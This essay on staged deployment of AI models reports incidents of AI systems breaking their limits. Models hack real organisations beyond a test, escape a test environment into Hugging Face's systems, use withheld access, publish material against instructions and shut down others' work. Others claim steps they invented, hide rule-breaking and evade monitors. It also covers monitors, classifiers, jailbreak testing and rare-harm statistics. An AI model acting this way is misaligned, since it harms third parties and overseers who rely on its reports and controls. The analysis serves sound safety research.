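This seems to have happened in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's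 behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe it is in a simulation.

The incident also shows that a test can hurt people. Testers often switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do, so they need to contain the model by other means. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run and reconsidered how the tests were designed before resuming most of its work.

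A developer that cannot fully trust its tests has to rely more on watching how the model behaves during use, but monitoring is getting harder too. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Developers commonly have one model check another's actions and written reasoning, which works less well if that reasoning poorly reflects what the monitored model is doing.

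### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used most of these tools on Mythos Preview before its own staff could use the model widely. It had previously let staff use a new model as soon as it judged the model ready from tests during training, so early versions could act as agents on the company's own systems. Because Mythos Preview had improved so much in training, Anthropic limited access to the first deployable version to a small testing group for 24 hours, during which other staff could not run it as an agent.

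During that time, the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen checks in parallel. Alignment researchers study whether models behave as intended, and interpretability researchers study how they work inside. The checks included an automated audit of the model's behaviour in invented scenarios and tests of a version altered to suppress its awareness of tests. The teams also examined whether the model could evade safeguards, whether it was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities, and how well it could reason without writing anything down. They replayed a week of real coding requests from staff and reviewed the model's recent behaviour in training. Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

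The teams found no evidence that the model had coherent aims that conflicted with its developer's. It refused to attempt the thefts even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing secret side-tasks without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes claimed to have completed steps that it had made up. The teams recommended going ahead, research leaders reviewed the recommendation, and staff got access on 24 February 2026.

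Anthropic then observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions of the model. The model was usually trying to finish a user's task, but in ways the user had not wanted. It used access that staff had deliberately withheld, and it made internal material public. When a researcher asked it to stop one job, it shut down other people's work as well. In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions during internal testing, it appeared to hide something it knew to be against the rules.

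The 24-hour review missed the most concerning of this behaviour, and Anthropic later examined why. The behaviour occurred in long sessions on networked computers, and the automated auditor could not easily imitate very long sessions convincingly. Many of the worst actions were also rare, so the teams would have needed far more transcripts to see them. Restricting access to a small group limited the damage the model could do during the review, but it also exposed the model to less variety than wider use would. Anthropic adds that the short deadline encouraged people to concentrate on the most blatant failures.

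Staff also changed how they used the model. On tests of its decisions alone, every version of Mythos Preview that staff used looked safer than Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model. Because it was so reliable, staff gave it harder tasks and more access, and checked on it less often. This meant it could do more damage when it did go wrong. A week of staff requests written for older models could hardly have shown this.

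Anthropic's monitoring during training had revealed loosely similar behaviour, which raised some concern, but it was unclear whether the model would behave that way in real use. A monitored stage is a good way to find out. Anthropic could have added a smaller one, perhaps with fifty engineers giving the model long tasks for a week, before opening it to staff widely. That would have put fewer systems at risk, though the behaviour was so rare that it might not have appeared.

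Anthropic adjusted the model's training several times in response. The company says the final version still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake but has not shown the same severe misbehaviour. A small pilot with outside partners produced no reports of serious incidents of this kind, so a developer relying only on such a pilot might have concluded that nothing was wrong. Anthropic then offered the model only to selected organisations for defensive security work. It plans to repeat the review for future models, with rehearsals on earlier versions and more tests inside the tools that staff use.

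### OpenAI's pause and the tests it built from incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI described what happened when it allowed limited, monitored internal use of a model that could work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI started with a smaller group and withdrew access when problems appeared.

Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they met a barrier, but this model often kept trying. In one case, it was instructed to post a result only to an internal channel, but it published the result on a public website, following the rules of a public benchmark that told participants to publish. In another case, it tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately.

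OpenAI quickly withdrew the published result, but other people working on the benchmark had already seen it. Six later record entries cite it, including one from an Anthropic model that another company was evaluating. The consequences were harmless, but they show that a model can affect the outside world while only its developer's staff have access.

Many safeguards for AI assistants check one action at a time. A model that works for hours or days can take a series of steps that each look acceptable but together lead to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access and rebuilt its safeguards to check whole sessions.

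The company first used the failures seen in these incidents to design tests that might provoke similar ones. It found that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, so it trained this model to remember them better. It then added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. It also gave users a clearer view of what the model had done.

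OpenAI checked the new monitoring by rerunning a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards. It gave no rates for misbehaviour before and after the changes, so outsiders cannot tell how large the improvement was.

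Incidents are a good basis for tests because they contain details of real use that people find hard to invent. But OpenAI had designed its new safeguards in response to failures like the ones it reran, so its results are fair evidence that those failures are less likely to recur and weaker evidence about new ones. A developer can get a better check by building safeguards from some incidents and testing them on the rest. It should also vary the task, the tools and the obstacle, so that a model cannot pass just by avoiding one action. Shevlane and colleagues similarly want developers to use training to correct the underlying problem rather than superficially change how a model scores.

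### The objection that internal use is already dangerous

Both companies used their own staff as the first stage, which makes sense if most of the danger comes from outsiders. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, disputes that premise. It compares testing before release to crash-testing a car, which works because cars mainly endanger the people who buy them. A powerful AI model, however, can harm the public while only its developer has it. Thieves may steal the weights, employees may misuse the model, or the model may act against its developer's wishes, even during training.

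A developer can stop internal use if it finds misuse or dangerous behaviour, but somebody could still steal the model's weights. METR also objects to keeping a model secret until release, because the public bears these risks in the meantime without knowing about them or agreeing to them.

METR still considers testing before release necessary. It wants developers to forecast future models' abilities and to test for dangerous ones earlier, before widespread internal use at the latest. It also asks them to secure the weights before building more powerful models, monitor internal use, and publish their policies for managing these risks. Stronger protection for whistleblowers would help the public know whether companies follow those policies.

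Anthropic's 24-hour review meets the minimum for early testing. In both cases the company also monitored internal use and found behaviour that its tests had missed, as METR had hoped, though often only after the model had acted. The cases are much less relevant to METR's worries about theft and misuse by staff. Anthropic's specialists checked whether Mythos Preview would steal its own weights, but that check doesn't show whether a spy could steal them.

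The companies were also slow to inform the public. Anthropic published its account on 7 April, six weeks after staff got wide access to the model. By the time OpenAI published its account, it had already paused its model, changed it and restored access. Each company deserves credit for describing its failures, but the public could not comment when the risk was highest.

A more serious incident in July 2026 supports METR's objection. During internal hacking tests with some safeguards switched off, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls this the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified, and attributes it mainly to a research model available only inside the company. No restriction on outside access could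 have prevented it. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the preceding weeks.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that the safeguards it uses in its products would have detected the attack. Its internal tests therefore lacked protection that its products already had. In August, two METR staff and a contractor from another research group published their own findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The public could then read an account by people outside OpenAI, but only after a break-in at another company.

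The public could learn about such risks sooner if companies reported on them regularly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers both released and unreleased models, and has sections on the review before internal deployment and the monitoring of internal use. This partly meets METR's request, though a company can report only what it has noticed.

In 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In a contractor's tests, the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had accidentally been connected to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts. Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, only in August, while it was collecting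 records to share with METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic might have taken even longer to find the January incident if METR had not been due to see the records.

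## Choosing what to limit at each stage

When a developer lets outsiders use a model, it has to decide what to hold back. It can release a smaller or weaker version, choose who has access, switch off some functions, cap the volume of use, require a person to approve the model's actions, or keep the weights private. Each limit prevents some harms, so the developer learns nothing about them while the limit is in place. For example, a company that launches a chatbot without web browsing will get no reports of harm from browsing until it turns that function on.

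### Capping the volume of use

A developer that sends a product to a few users first can find common faults before they reach everyone. CrowdStrike, a security company, skipped this step on 19 July 2024, when it sent a new configuration file to Windows computers running Falcon, its program for detecting attacks. The file required 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read the missing one. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

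CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon itself in stages, and customers could stay a version or two behind. But it sent configuration files to everyone at once, because they describe the latest attacks and customers want that protection quickly. Because of a bug, the company's checking software passed the faulty file.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did little for machines that had already crashed. Many could not stay on long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. If the company had started with 1 per cent of those machines, about 85,000 would have received the file. The fault appeared almost at once, so an hour's wait would have been enough to detect it, and the other customers would have gone without the new protection for only that hour. CrowdStrike has since said that it will release these files in stages too.

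This fault was obvious and affected nearly every machine that received the file. A small first group is much less useful for finding rare faults or harms that depend on a crowd, such as the sway of the Millennium Bridge.

With a hosted AI model, the developer can also cap how much each person uses it, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. A quota of a hundred messages a day will frustrate a spammer, but the developer won't find out what the spammer would do with a million. A developer who raises a quota can lower it again within minutes, although customers whose products depend on the higher limit will object.

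### Releasing smaller versions first: GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but released only a version with 124 million parameters, withholding the full model, which had 1.5 billion. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. The company promised to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it committed to releasing the models in stages and published a version with 355 million parameters. It released a 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model in November.

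OpenAI used the time between releases for research, much of it by outsiders who had access to larger versions than the public did. In May, it published text samples from all four sizes, about 250,000 for each model and setting, so that people who couldn't run the full model could still study its writing. By August, OpenAI had four research partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon tested for bias. The University of Texas at Austin examined whether people could still detect the model's text after someone retrained the model on a particular subject.

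The Cornell researchers found that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. Later, people gave text from the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The Middlebury researchers retrained GPT-2 on writing from four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and showed that it could produce propaganda for them.

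OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text. In August the company had written that a detector in real use would probably need to be right at least 99.9 per cent of the time. If 10,000 posts out of a million are machine-written, a detector that misclassifies 5 per cent of each kind will catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 written by people, so about five in six flagged posts will be human-written. A detector that is right 99.9 per cent of the time will catch 9,990 machine-written posts and wrongly flag only 990 written by people.

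When OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2, it saw people discussing the model as a tool for spam and phishing but reported no strong evidence that anyone had used it for either. Misuse could have gone unnoticed, because anyone could run the published versions on their own computer, where OpenAI couldn't see what they did. OpenAI later kept GPT-3 on its own servers, where it could see how people used the model, and caught hundreds of people attempting misuse.

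In November, OpenAI said that the small gain in credibility over the 774-million-parameter version made it more inclined to release the full model. The previous step, from 355 million to 774 million parameters, had raised the credibility score more than three times as much. A small gain is a reasonable argument for taking one step, but a developer that compares each version only with the last could reach a dangerous model by small steps without finding a reason to stop. A developer should therefore also decide at the start how convincing or capable a model it is willing to publish.

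By then other people had made the delay much less useful. OpenAI had expected some researchers to reproduce its results, and hoped only to limit how many did and gain time for discussion. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. The same month, two graduate students at Brown University replicated the full model and published their version. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a commentary written at the time, points out that neither had a background in language modelling. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that other developers had released larger language models since August. It said it had kept to its plan to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

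The decision to withhold the model annoyed many researchers, who could not check OpenAI's results without the code and training details. The commentary reports their complaint but defends the decision, arguing that a powerful and dangerous technology needs some kind of gatekeeping. MIT Technology Review said the process let research partners measure threats that had previously been speculative. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington were also persuaded, and took similar approaches with their own models.

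The research was useful, but most of it depended on partners with access to the full model and on the published samples, so OpenAI could have obtained that part without publishing the smaller models. Publishing them added a chance to see how the public would use them, but OpenAI gave up most of that chance by letting people download them. It also could not take back any version that turned out to be harmful. A developer that hosts a small model avoids both problems, though it will still learn little about abilities that only the larger model has.

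### Choosing who has access: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic limited who could use Claude Mythos Preview without reducing the model's capabilities. After the internal review and the small pilot with outside partners, it gave a wider group access on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use the model for defensive security, such as finding flaws in their own software and in open-source programs, or simulating attacks on their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

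Anthropic restricted the model because the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Someone who learns of such a flaw can repair it or use it to break in, so the company wanted defenders to start looking for flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

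In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026), an independent software developer, thought the caution justified, while remarking that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create excitement about it. People who maintain Linux and curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had no stake in Anthropic's publicity, and they had recently seen AI-assisted reports of security flaws go from mostly rubbish to mostly good. Their experience concerned AI tools generally, but it makes the company's account of its strongest model easier to believe.

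By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The model found flaws faster than people could check them, report them and distribute repairs, a problem that tests of the model alone would have missed. Anthropic therefore began to shift its support towards those later steps.

The developer learned much less about misuse from the partners' work, since a company looking for security flaws in its own software has little reason to attack anyone. The developer can fairly easily withdraw access from some fifty organisations because it knows who they are. But those organisations will still know about any flaws they have already found.

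Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it eventually wanted to offer everyone a model of similar ability. To do that, it needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to introduce them with an upcoming model from its less capable Opus series. Anyone who got past them would reach a less dangerous model, and Anthropic could meanwhile find out which harmless requests the safeguards blocked by mistake.

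Deploying a safeguard on a weaker model first is a good way to find its ordinary faults, but it may make the safeguard look stronger than it is. A criminal has less to gain from breaking into a weaker model and so will probably put less effort into it. Before relying on the safeguard to protect the stronger model, the developer also needs to have skilled people attack it on that model.

### Switching functions off

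On 9 June, Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had the new safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners without the safeguards against hacking.

Fable 5 uses separate AI systems, called classifiers, to check for dangerous requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train a rival model on Claude's answers. When a classifier detects one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic made the classifiers cautious at first and planned to narrow them after launch. This is the right order because a developer can easily unblock harmless questions later but can't take back dangerous instructions.

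The classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, but they affected some users far more than others. Most questions about biology and chemistry went to the older model, so a biologist might encounter the safeguards constantly while a novelist never noticed them. A developer should measure wrongful blocking separately for each kind of user.

Anthropic's evidence that the safeguards worked included more than 1,000 hours of attacks by outsiders competing for rewards. None of the outsiders found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets past the safeguards for almost any request, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. A week before the launch, Anthropic had written in its post about expanding Glasswing that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for general access.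 Its tests may have finished in that week, but anyone judging the release from outside should still ask what changed the company's mind.

After an interruption ordered by the US government, Anthropic kept to this pattern. In September it made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. It did the same with version 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the two are still the same underlying model and that organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The cybersecurity programme now has three levels of access, so applicants don't have to ask for more than their work requires.

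Unlike a preview that leads to general release, the two levels could last indefinitely. They let the developer watch a very large number of people use the model for ordinary work, so the developer should find faults in that work quickly. Blocked requests show what people wanted to do with the restricted functions, but not what would have happened if they had succeeded. The developer can also tighten the classifiers for everyone at once. The main danger is that anyone who gets past the classifiers has the full abilities of Mythos.

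Anthropic keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days by default so that it can catch attackers who spread their work over many requests. Some businesses do not want a supplier to hold their data. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a planned alternative, in which automated systems check prompts and answers that stay in the customer's own storage.

Companies also limit access for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscription plans only until 22 June, after which subscribers were to pay extra until the company had enough computing capacity. The end of this limit did not depend on any safety finding, though an outsider could mistake the limit for caution.

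Google used similar limits for Gemini 4 Argon. On 30 September 2026 it gave the model to a small group of trusted cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Digital Journal, 2026) reported that the company was withholding it from the public for the time being. The vetted defenders reportedly got access without guardrails (Kovacs, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, 2026). Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for checking models before release. Google said it would expand access after more testing, starting with paying subscribers (Mills, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, 2026).

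Thirteen days later, Google opened Argon to subscribers on two of its paid plans and to paying developers. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* that Google says this version is good at refusing requests for malicious code and asks for human approval when it meets an obstacle. Oberoi adds that these are Google's own results and may differ in real use.

The defenders could tell Google a lot about how well Argon finds security flaws, but little about its guardrails, because they were using the model without them. Google promised more testing, but outsiders could not tell from that promise what result would have kept the model restricted. Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, understood that access would widen once the company was convinced the model was robust enough. Google may well have had a strict internal standard for robustness,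 but readers of the announcements could not have used it to predict or check the decision to widen access.

### Requiring approval for the model's actions

A developer of an agent can require a person to approve each action before the agent takes it. This lets the developer learn about dangerous actions before they cause harm. If an agent proposes to delete a customer's database and the user refuses, the database is kept and the developer has a record of what the agent would have done. The developer should study refused actions as carefully as aviation authorities study near misses.

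Requiring users to approve a model's actions works badly when there are too many to review. A user who has approved hundreds of harmless actions in an afternoon is unlikely to read the next one closely. If the user approves it anyway, the developer may see the approval in the log and wrongly conclude that the user considered the action safe. People also become less careful as a model improves. Anthropic's staff, for example, gave Mythos Preview harder tasks and checked on it less often.

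An agent should need a person's approval only where a mistake would be hard to undo. For example, an agent that handles a small firm's invoices could at first read documents freely but need permission to change them. If its proposed changes were nearly always right, the developer could let it edit drafts alone but still require approval before it paid a supplier or sent an email outside the firm. Later, the developer could allow payments of up to £50 without approval. At each step, the developer would have a record of what the agent had proposed while a person was still checking.

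Requiring a person to approve each of an agent's actions hides harm that comes from a long series of acceptable steps. This problem led OpenAI to monitor whole sessions. Approving each action also gives the developer little evidence of what the agent will do over a weekend with nobody there to ask. If the developer removes the approval requirement, it can restore it at any time by changing a setting, but it can't undo a payment or an email the agent has already sent.

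### Publishing the weights: Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot offered its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers from 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. During those 12 days, Moonshot could have learned which requests got past its safeguards, what people used the model for and where the model commonly failed. It could still have corrected the model or postponed publishing the weights.

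Developers cannot learn from a hosted stage how people will alter a model once they have the weights. They can find out some of this in advance by retraining the model themselves, as an attacker would, and testing the result, as the Middlebury researchers did when they trained GPT-2 to write propaganda. Solaiman says that substantial research into a model's social effects generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years, so 12 days is enough only for problems that appear quickly.

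Publishing a model's weights also removes some of the protection that a hosted model has. Classifiers like those on Fable 5 run alongside the model, and anyone who downloads the weights can leave them out. Moonshot therefore tried to build some protection into the model itself. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent, still well above its predecessor's 33 per cent.

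This kind of protection has the advantage of staying with the model when people download it. But most of the hacking ability remained, so the published model was still far more capable of hacking than the one before it. Someone who has the missing material can also train the model on it.

If Moonshot later finds a serious fault, it can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch. Most honest users probably will, but a criminal who finds the fault useful has good reason to keep the old copy. Publishing a model is therefore a much bigger decision than any earlier widening of access, and a developer should make it separately, even if the hosted stage went well. The developer should ask whether the model would still be acceptable without any external safeguards, since some users will run it that way.

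### Who should get access first

When early access helps people defend themselves, the developer's choice of partners also determines who stays exposed for longer. All 11 partners that Anthropic named in April were American. When the company added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries in June, it acknowledged that the whole initial group had included few from power, water, healthcare or communications. For the eight weeks in between, a water company outside the programme had to rely on its suppliers to find and repair flaws for it.

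Starting with large software suppliers makes sense because it protects many people quickly. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, hospitals that have never heard of Glasswing become safer. Anthropic looked for partners where a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of the June group, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But this approach will tend to miss specialised software with few users, such as the program that controls one region's reservoirs.

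Early access can also be a commercial advantage, because a security company with the best model can offer a service that its competitors can't match. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services as examples of the defenders it puts first. That priority is easy to justify because of the harm an attack on them would do. But Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes the trusted group as Google Cloud customers, government agencies and cybersecurity partners. Giving priority to Google Cloud customers is harder to justify, since a hospital that rents its computers from Amazon needs protection just as much.

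OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) argues that defenders should have broad access, and that the amount should increase with trust, validation and safeguards. This principle may be less fair than it sounds, because a large company can prove its trustworthiness more easily than a volunteer who maintains a small open-source program. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools for cyber defence, but Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion.

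A developer can make the choice of early users fairer by publishing its criteria, letting anyone apply and giving reasons when it refuses. It should also pay for access for important defenders that cannot afford it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes a neutral board to choose early users, which could reduce suspicion of favouritism. It also recommends outside audits during the staged release. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. Such a body would need to decide quickly, because defenders benefit from early access only while attackers lack similar models.

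Even fairly chosen defenders would be very unlike the public, so the developer can run a second, separate group. It could invite the public to apply, draw 2,000 people by lot while making sure they include different ages and languages, and give them the version with all its safeguards on. A lottery gives every applicant the same chance and produces a more varied group than the developer's own contacts would. But some of the winners might be criminals, so the developer still has to choose people it has reason to trust when it hands out a model that can break into computers.

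## How large and how long a stage must be

If a developer chooses 2,000 early users at random and none of them is harmed, the product may be safe, or the harm may be too rare to have affected any of them. With more users, the developer is more likely to find rare harms.

### What a stage without incidents proves

Suppose a product seriously harms each user with probability p, and that what happens to one user has no bearing on what happens to another. Each user escapes with probability 1 − p, so all n users escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one case is therefore

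1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the product harms one user in 1,000, a group of 2,000 users has an 86 per cent chance of including at least one case. If it harms one in 10,000, the chance is only 18 per cent.

A developer that has seen no cases can use the same formula to find how high p could be before seeing none would be surprising. Statisticians usually count a result as surprising if it had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

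Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works well for groups of more than 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. A surgeon who has done 100 such operations without a death can be 95 per cent confident only that the risk of death is below about 3 per cent, and a 3 per cent risk would be alarming for a routine procedure.

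The same arithmetic applies to a preview. If 5,000 people use a product and none suffers serious harm, the rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3 in 5,000. At that rate, 720,000 people would be seriously harmed among 1.2 billion users, roughly the number OpenAI has each week. This is an upper limit, and the true number may be zero. But if the true rate were 3 in 5,000, a preview with 5,000 people would still show no cases about one time in twenty.

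The developer also has to decide whether to count conversations or people. If 5,000 people hold 200 conversations each and no harm appears in the million conversations, that limits the rate to 3 per million. Counting conversations works better for a fault that occurs at random, such as a garbled answer. If the harm depends on who the user is, the developer should count people, because 200 conversations with the same resilient person add little. Even a large number of conversations may be too few to reveal a rare fault. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview appeared to hide rule-breaking in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, so a developer would need at least 300,000 interactions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a case.

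### Correcting for incomplete monitoring and unusual users

The rule of three assumes that the developer notices every case. If monitoring catches only a fifth of them, 5,000 users provide only as much information as 1,000 would with perfect monitoring. The upper limit rises from 1 in 1,667 to 1 in 333, and the developer needs 25,000 users to bring it back down. People fail to report even harms as visible as car crashes. In the United States, they report about 190 crashes for every 100 million miles driven, but one estimate puts the true figure at 382.

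Early users may also include too few of the people most at risk. Suppose a budgeting assistant gives dangerous advice only to people who are heavily in debt, and they make up one in 20 of the public but one in 200 of the testers. A stage of 5,000 people will include about 25 of them, where a representative group would include 250. The developer could reach 250 by recruiting another 45,000 testers in the same mix, but recruiting another 225 people who are heavily in debt would cost far less. Targeted recruitment works only when the developer knows which group is at risk.

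These corrections multiply. If the budgeting assistant's monitoring also catches only a fifth of cases, it could detect no harm in a stage of 5,000 people even if the product harms more than half of all its heavily indebted users.

Interactions may also resemble one another. Suppose that 20 firms produce 100,000 interactions, 5,000 each. Staff at one firm do similar work under similar instructions, so if the model handles one request properly, it will probably handle the next. Statisticians describe this resemblance with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if outcomes within a firm are no more alike than outcomes in general, and 1 if they are all the same. With m interactions from each firm, the total of n is worth only about

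n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent interactions. A correlation of 0.01 sounds negligible, but here it makes the divisor about 51, so the 100,000 interactions are worth about 2,000. If none of them goes wrong, the upper limit is about 1 in 650, whereas 100,000 independent interactions would have given 1 in 33,000.

A longer preview with the same 20 firms would hardly help. Even a million interactions would be worth just under 2,000 independent ones, because the developer would mostly be watching the same kinds of work again. If the original 100,000 interactions came from 200 firms, they would be worth about 16,700. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 had roughly 20 companies, so the volume of their use is by itself a poor measure of how much OpenAI could learn.

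The formula is only a rough guide for very rare harms, because nobody can measure how strongly an event clusters before it has happened. The developer has to use the correlation from a more common fault, such as wrong answers or needless refusals. It should also try a higher figure to check whether its conclusion still holds.

### Driverless cars and the cost of measuring a rate

Showing that a harm is rarer than some limit takes far less evidence than measuring how common it is. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates both amounts for driverless cars. In the United States, 1.09 people die in crashes for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a company would have to drive its cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they do no worse. A hundred cars running day and night at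 an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Real cars will sometimes kill people, so a company would also want to know the actual death rate. The more deaths it counts, the more precisely it can estimate that rate. To estimate the rate to within 20 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, it needs to count (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², or about 96 deaths. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, they would drive 8.8 billion miles before causing that many deaths, which would take the same hundred cars about 400 years.

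Google had driven its test fleet about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a death. That was no evidence that the cars' death rate was low, since human drivers average only about one death per 90 million miles. A few million miles would have been enough to learn something about the injury rate, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before selling the cars by test-driving alone. They wanted new testing methods and regulations designed to change as evidence came in.

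The table applies the same reasoning to a staged deployment. Its last column assumes that the developer notices every case.

| Product harms | Users for a 95% chance of at least one case | The same, if monitoring catches a fifth of cases | Users to measure the rate to within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 user in 100 | 300 | 1,500 | 9,600 |
| 1 user in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15,000 | 96,000 |
| 1 user in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150,000 | 960,000 |
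| 1 user in 1 million | 3 million | 15 million | 96 million |

A developer therefore needs to know what its decision at the gate will depend on before it can choose the size of a stage. If it will stop at the first serious case, the numbers in the second or third column are enough. If it wants to know whether a new model causes fewer cases than the old one, it needs numbers closer to those in the last column, and often larger, because a modest improvement is hard to distinguish from chance.

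A larger stage can be shorter. A fleet of 10,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in about six and a half weeks, and a popular chatbot can collect a million conversations in less than a day. But a test that large is close to ordinary use, and the public bears the risk of any harm it reveals. When a company changes a car's software or retrains a model, the evidence it has already collected applies to the earlier version. Some of that evidence will carry over if the change is small, but for a new model the developer should assume that it has to start counting miles or conversations again.

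### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Developers can learn more from a small test by looking at near misses. A normal test records whether each query got a bad answer. But language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that usually gets a refusal may get dangerous instructions on the thousandth attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study largely by researchers at Anthropic, therefore estimates each query's chance of getting a bad answer, which it calls the query's elicitation probability. The researchers estimate this either by repeating the query many times or by reading the probabilities that the model gives to particular words.

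Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that these grow in a regular way as the number of queries rises. They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. If Q(n) is the score that only one query in n exceeds, then for large n

ln(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b

where a and b are constants. This is a straight line, so the researchers fit it to the ten scores and extend it to a much larger n.

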